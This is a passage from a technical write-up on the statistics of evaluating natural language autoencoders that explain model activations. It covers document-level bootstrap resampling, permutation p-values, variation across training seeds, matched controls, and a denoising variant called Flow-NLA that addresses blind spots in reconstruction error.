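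**Resampling whole documents.** The 2,000 activations are not independent, because activations from the same text tend to be similar. Resampling whole documents accounts for this. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* measures the average dot product between standardised activations at different distances in the same text. It falls more slowly with distance in deeper layers, and the NLAs for Claude use activations from a layer two thirds of the way up. Sampling tokens far apart reduces the problem, but it is hard to say how far is enough. *Priors in Time* (2025) compares each token with those 5 to 20 tokens earlier, and does so separately for different positions because the similarity may change over the course of a text.

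What matters here is whether the differences between explanation and template are correlated within a document. They probably are, since an explanation that gets the subject right tends to help at every token. With $m$ activations per document and a correlation of $\rho$ between their differences, the variance of the average is larger than for independent observations by a factor of

$$1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

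With five activations per document and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 3, so the 2,000 activations give about as much information as 667 independent ones. If the naive 95 percent interval for the gain is 0.23 to 0.27, the correct one is about 0.22 to 0.28. Miller found a larger effect on a reading test with many questions about each passage, where the correct standard error was 3.05 times the naive one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40 to 60 percent too small.

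The bootstrap deals with this problem by resampling documents:

1. Draw 400 documents at random from the 400 test documents, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Include all five activations of each drawn document, with their errors under every condition.
3. Recompute the gain and the normalised gain.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and take the middle 95 percent of the results as the interval.

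Miller gives a formula for simple averages and considers the bootstrap unnecessary for them, but he makes an exception for more complicated estimates. The normalised gain is such an estimate because it is a ratio of two uncertain quantities.

**Permutation tests.** To test whether the explanations have anything to do with their activations, the team draws $B$ random pairings and counts the number $b$ that score at least as high as the true pairing. The p-value is

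$$p = \frac{b + 1}{B + 1}$$

If $b$ of $B$ random pairings do at least as well as the true pairing, the p-value is $(b+1)/(B+1)$. The added ones count the true pairing itself. If the explanations were unrelated to the activations, the true pairing would be equally likely to take any rank among the $B+1$ pairings, so this is the chance that at most $b$ random pairings would do as well. For example, if none of 999 random pairings does as well, the p-value is 0.001.

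Using $b/B$ instead makes the p-value too small. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) shows that with 20 permutations, a test at the 5 percent level would give a false positive 9.5 percent of the time. The error matters most when there are many tests. With 1,000 permutations for each of 30,000 genes, about 30 p-values would be exactly zero even if none of the genes had any effect, and no correction for multiple testing could remove them. Testing thousands of explanations one by one would cause the same problem.

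*Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) shows that the formula is exact if the draws are all distinct and don't include the true pairing. Repeated draws make it slightly too cautious, but they are very unlikely with 400 documents. The random pairings differ from the re-pairing used for FVE in two ways. They may leave some explanations in place, because the test treats every pairing as equally likely. They should also move a document's five explanations together, because activations from one document aren't independent.

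A small p-value shows only that there is some link between the explanations and the activations. With 2,000 activations, explanations with an FVE of 0.02 might also reach a p-value of 0.001. To test the gain over the template, the team can instead randomly swap the labels "explanation" and "template", one whole document at a time, and count how often the resulting difference is at least as large as the real one.

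**Training seeds.** Resampling documents shows how much the result depends on the test texts, but not how much it depends on the training run. A second NLA trained with a different random seed will write somewhat different explanations. Suppose three seeds give gains of 0.22, 0.25 and 0.28. The 95 percent interval for the mean is then about 0.18 to 0.32. This is twice as wide as the interval from resampling documents, partly because three runs give only a rough estimate of the variation between seeds.

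Bazzani and Mossing train three seeds of nearly every variant. To measure the effect of their accuracy reward, they compare each finished NLA with the checkpoint it started from, so differences between seeds largely cancel out. Their intervals account only for variation from the choice of test items, but they plot each seed's result separately. They built a test of whether explanations reveal that the model has made up a fact, but decided not to use it to compare variants because the results varied too much between seeds.

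**Equal length and tuning.** Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that each doubling of the number of training steps raises FVE by roughly the same amount. A control that stops early therefore scores lower for that reason alone. The amount of data matters too. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (Zhang and Turner, 2026), the ordinary NLA reached 0.70 after training on 20,000 documents, compared with 0.75 for Anthropic's version trained on 100,000. Zhang and Turner attribute this 0.05 difference to the data. It is more than twice the 0.02 difference between their NLAs with ordinary and false warm starts.

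The team should train the control and the NLA on the same data for the same number of steps, and match the length of their texts as far as possible. It should also try as many learning rates for the control as for the NLA, and choose both final checkpoints by the same rule, using documents outside the test set.

### What reconstruction error cannot detect

Reconstruction error can't distinguish explanations whose activations have the same average, a limitation mentioned in the section on shuffled activations. Better statistics don't help with this. Lek and colleagues illustrate the limitation with activations in a plane. Each activation has length 1 and points right, left, up or down with equal probability.

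Let $\mu(z)$ be the average activation among those that fit the explanation $z$. The released NLAs compare vectors of length 1, so the reconstructor also has to return a vector $u$ of length 1. Expanding the square gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|h - u\|^2 \mid z\big] = 2 - 2\,\mu(z)\cdot u$$

The error is smallest when $u$ points in the same direction as $\mu(z)$, where it equals $2 - 2\|\mu(z)\|$. Without an explanation, the four directions average to zero, so the best error is 2.

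Now suppose the explanation correctly describes the activation as horizontal. Left and right remain, and they also average to zero. If the reconstructor returns "right", its error is 0 half of the time and 4 the other half. If it returns "up", the error is always 2. The average is 2 in both cases, so the explanation has halved the number of possibilities without improving the score. The result doesn't depend on the fixed length, because a reconstructor that could return a vector of any length would return zero and have an error of 1 with or without the explanation.

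| Explanation | Directions left | Information | Length of the average | Best error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0 bits | 0 | 2 |
| "Horizontal" | Right, left | 1 bit | 0 | 2 |
| "Up or right" | Up, right | 1 bit | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| "Right" | Right | 2 bits | 1 | 0 |

"Horizontal" and "up or right" each rule out two of the four directions, but only the second lowers the error. Equal FVE therefore doesn't imply equal information, including in the tie between explanations and templates above. Real activations are unlikely to cancel out so neatly, but something similar is conceivable. If a model represented "true" and "false" as opposite directions, the explanation "the model has decided whether the claim is true" would fit both, so the average would be near the midpoint and the explanation would raise FVE very little.

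Lek and colleagues' remedy, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a second input, a noisy copy of the activation:

$$x_t = a_t h + b_t \epsilon, \qquad a_t^2 + b_t^2 = 1$$

Here $\epsilon$ is random noise, and $a_t$ and $b_t$ set its strength. The reconstructor uses the explanation to help separate the activation from the noise. The verbalizer's reward increases as the remaining error, summed over many noise levels, decreases.

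In the example, the true direction is right, but noise has moved the activation to a point about equally far from right and up. Without an explanation, the best estimate lies between the two directions, and its squared error is about 0.44. The explanation "horizontal" rules out up, which reduces the error to about 0.01. Over all noise levels, the explanation raises the expected reward by about ln 2 nats, or one bit, which is exactly the amount of information it provides.

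The range of noise levels matters because both extremes are uninformative. With very little noise, the noisy copy already reveals the activation, so the explanation hardly matters. When the copy is pure noise, the task is ordinary reconstruction again. About 96 percent of the reward differences between competing explanations came from the middle half of the range.

FVE can rise while the reconstructor gets worse in other ways. This happened in an earlier version of the method, whose reward used sample activations that the reconstructor generated from each explanation. During training, FVE rose from 0.32 to 0.50. Outside the 64 main directions, however, the variance of the samples fell from 0.96 to 0.78 times that of real activations. The reconstructor was getting better at predicting the average and worse at representing the range of activations that fit an explanation.

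The final version made fewer unsupported or contradicted claims than ordinary NLAs but was no better at separating similar texts, as the section on hard negatives describes. Its writing also deteriorated less during training, gaining 0.23 to 0.32 defects per explanation, compared with 0.71 to 1.00 for ordinary NLAs. With its explanations, readers were slightly better at predicting whether Gemma would answer, refuse or ask for clarification, but worse at predicting this for Qwen and Apertus.

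Flow-NLA therefore seems to make explanations more accurate, but the experiments don't yet show that it captures the additional information that motivated it. Running the shuffled and template controls with a denoising reconstructor and comparing the gains in nats could test this. If explanations and templates tied on FVE but explanations gained more nats, the explanations would contain information that ordinary reconstruction error doesn't measure.
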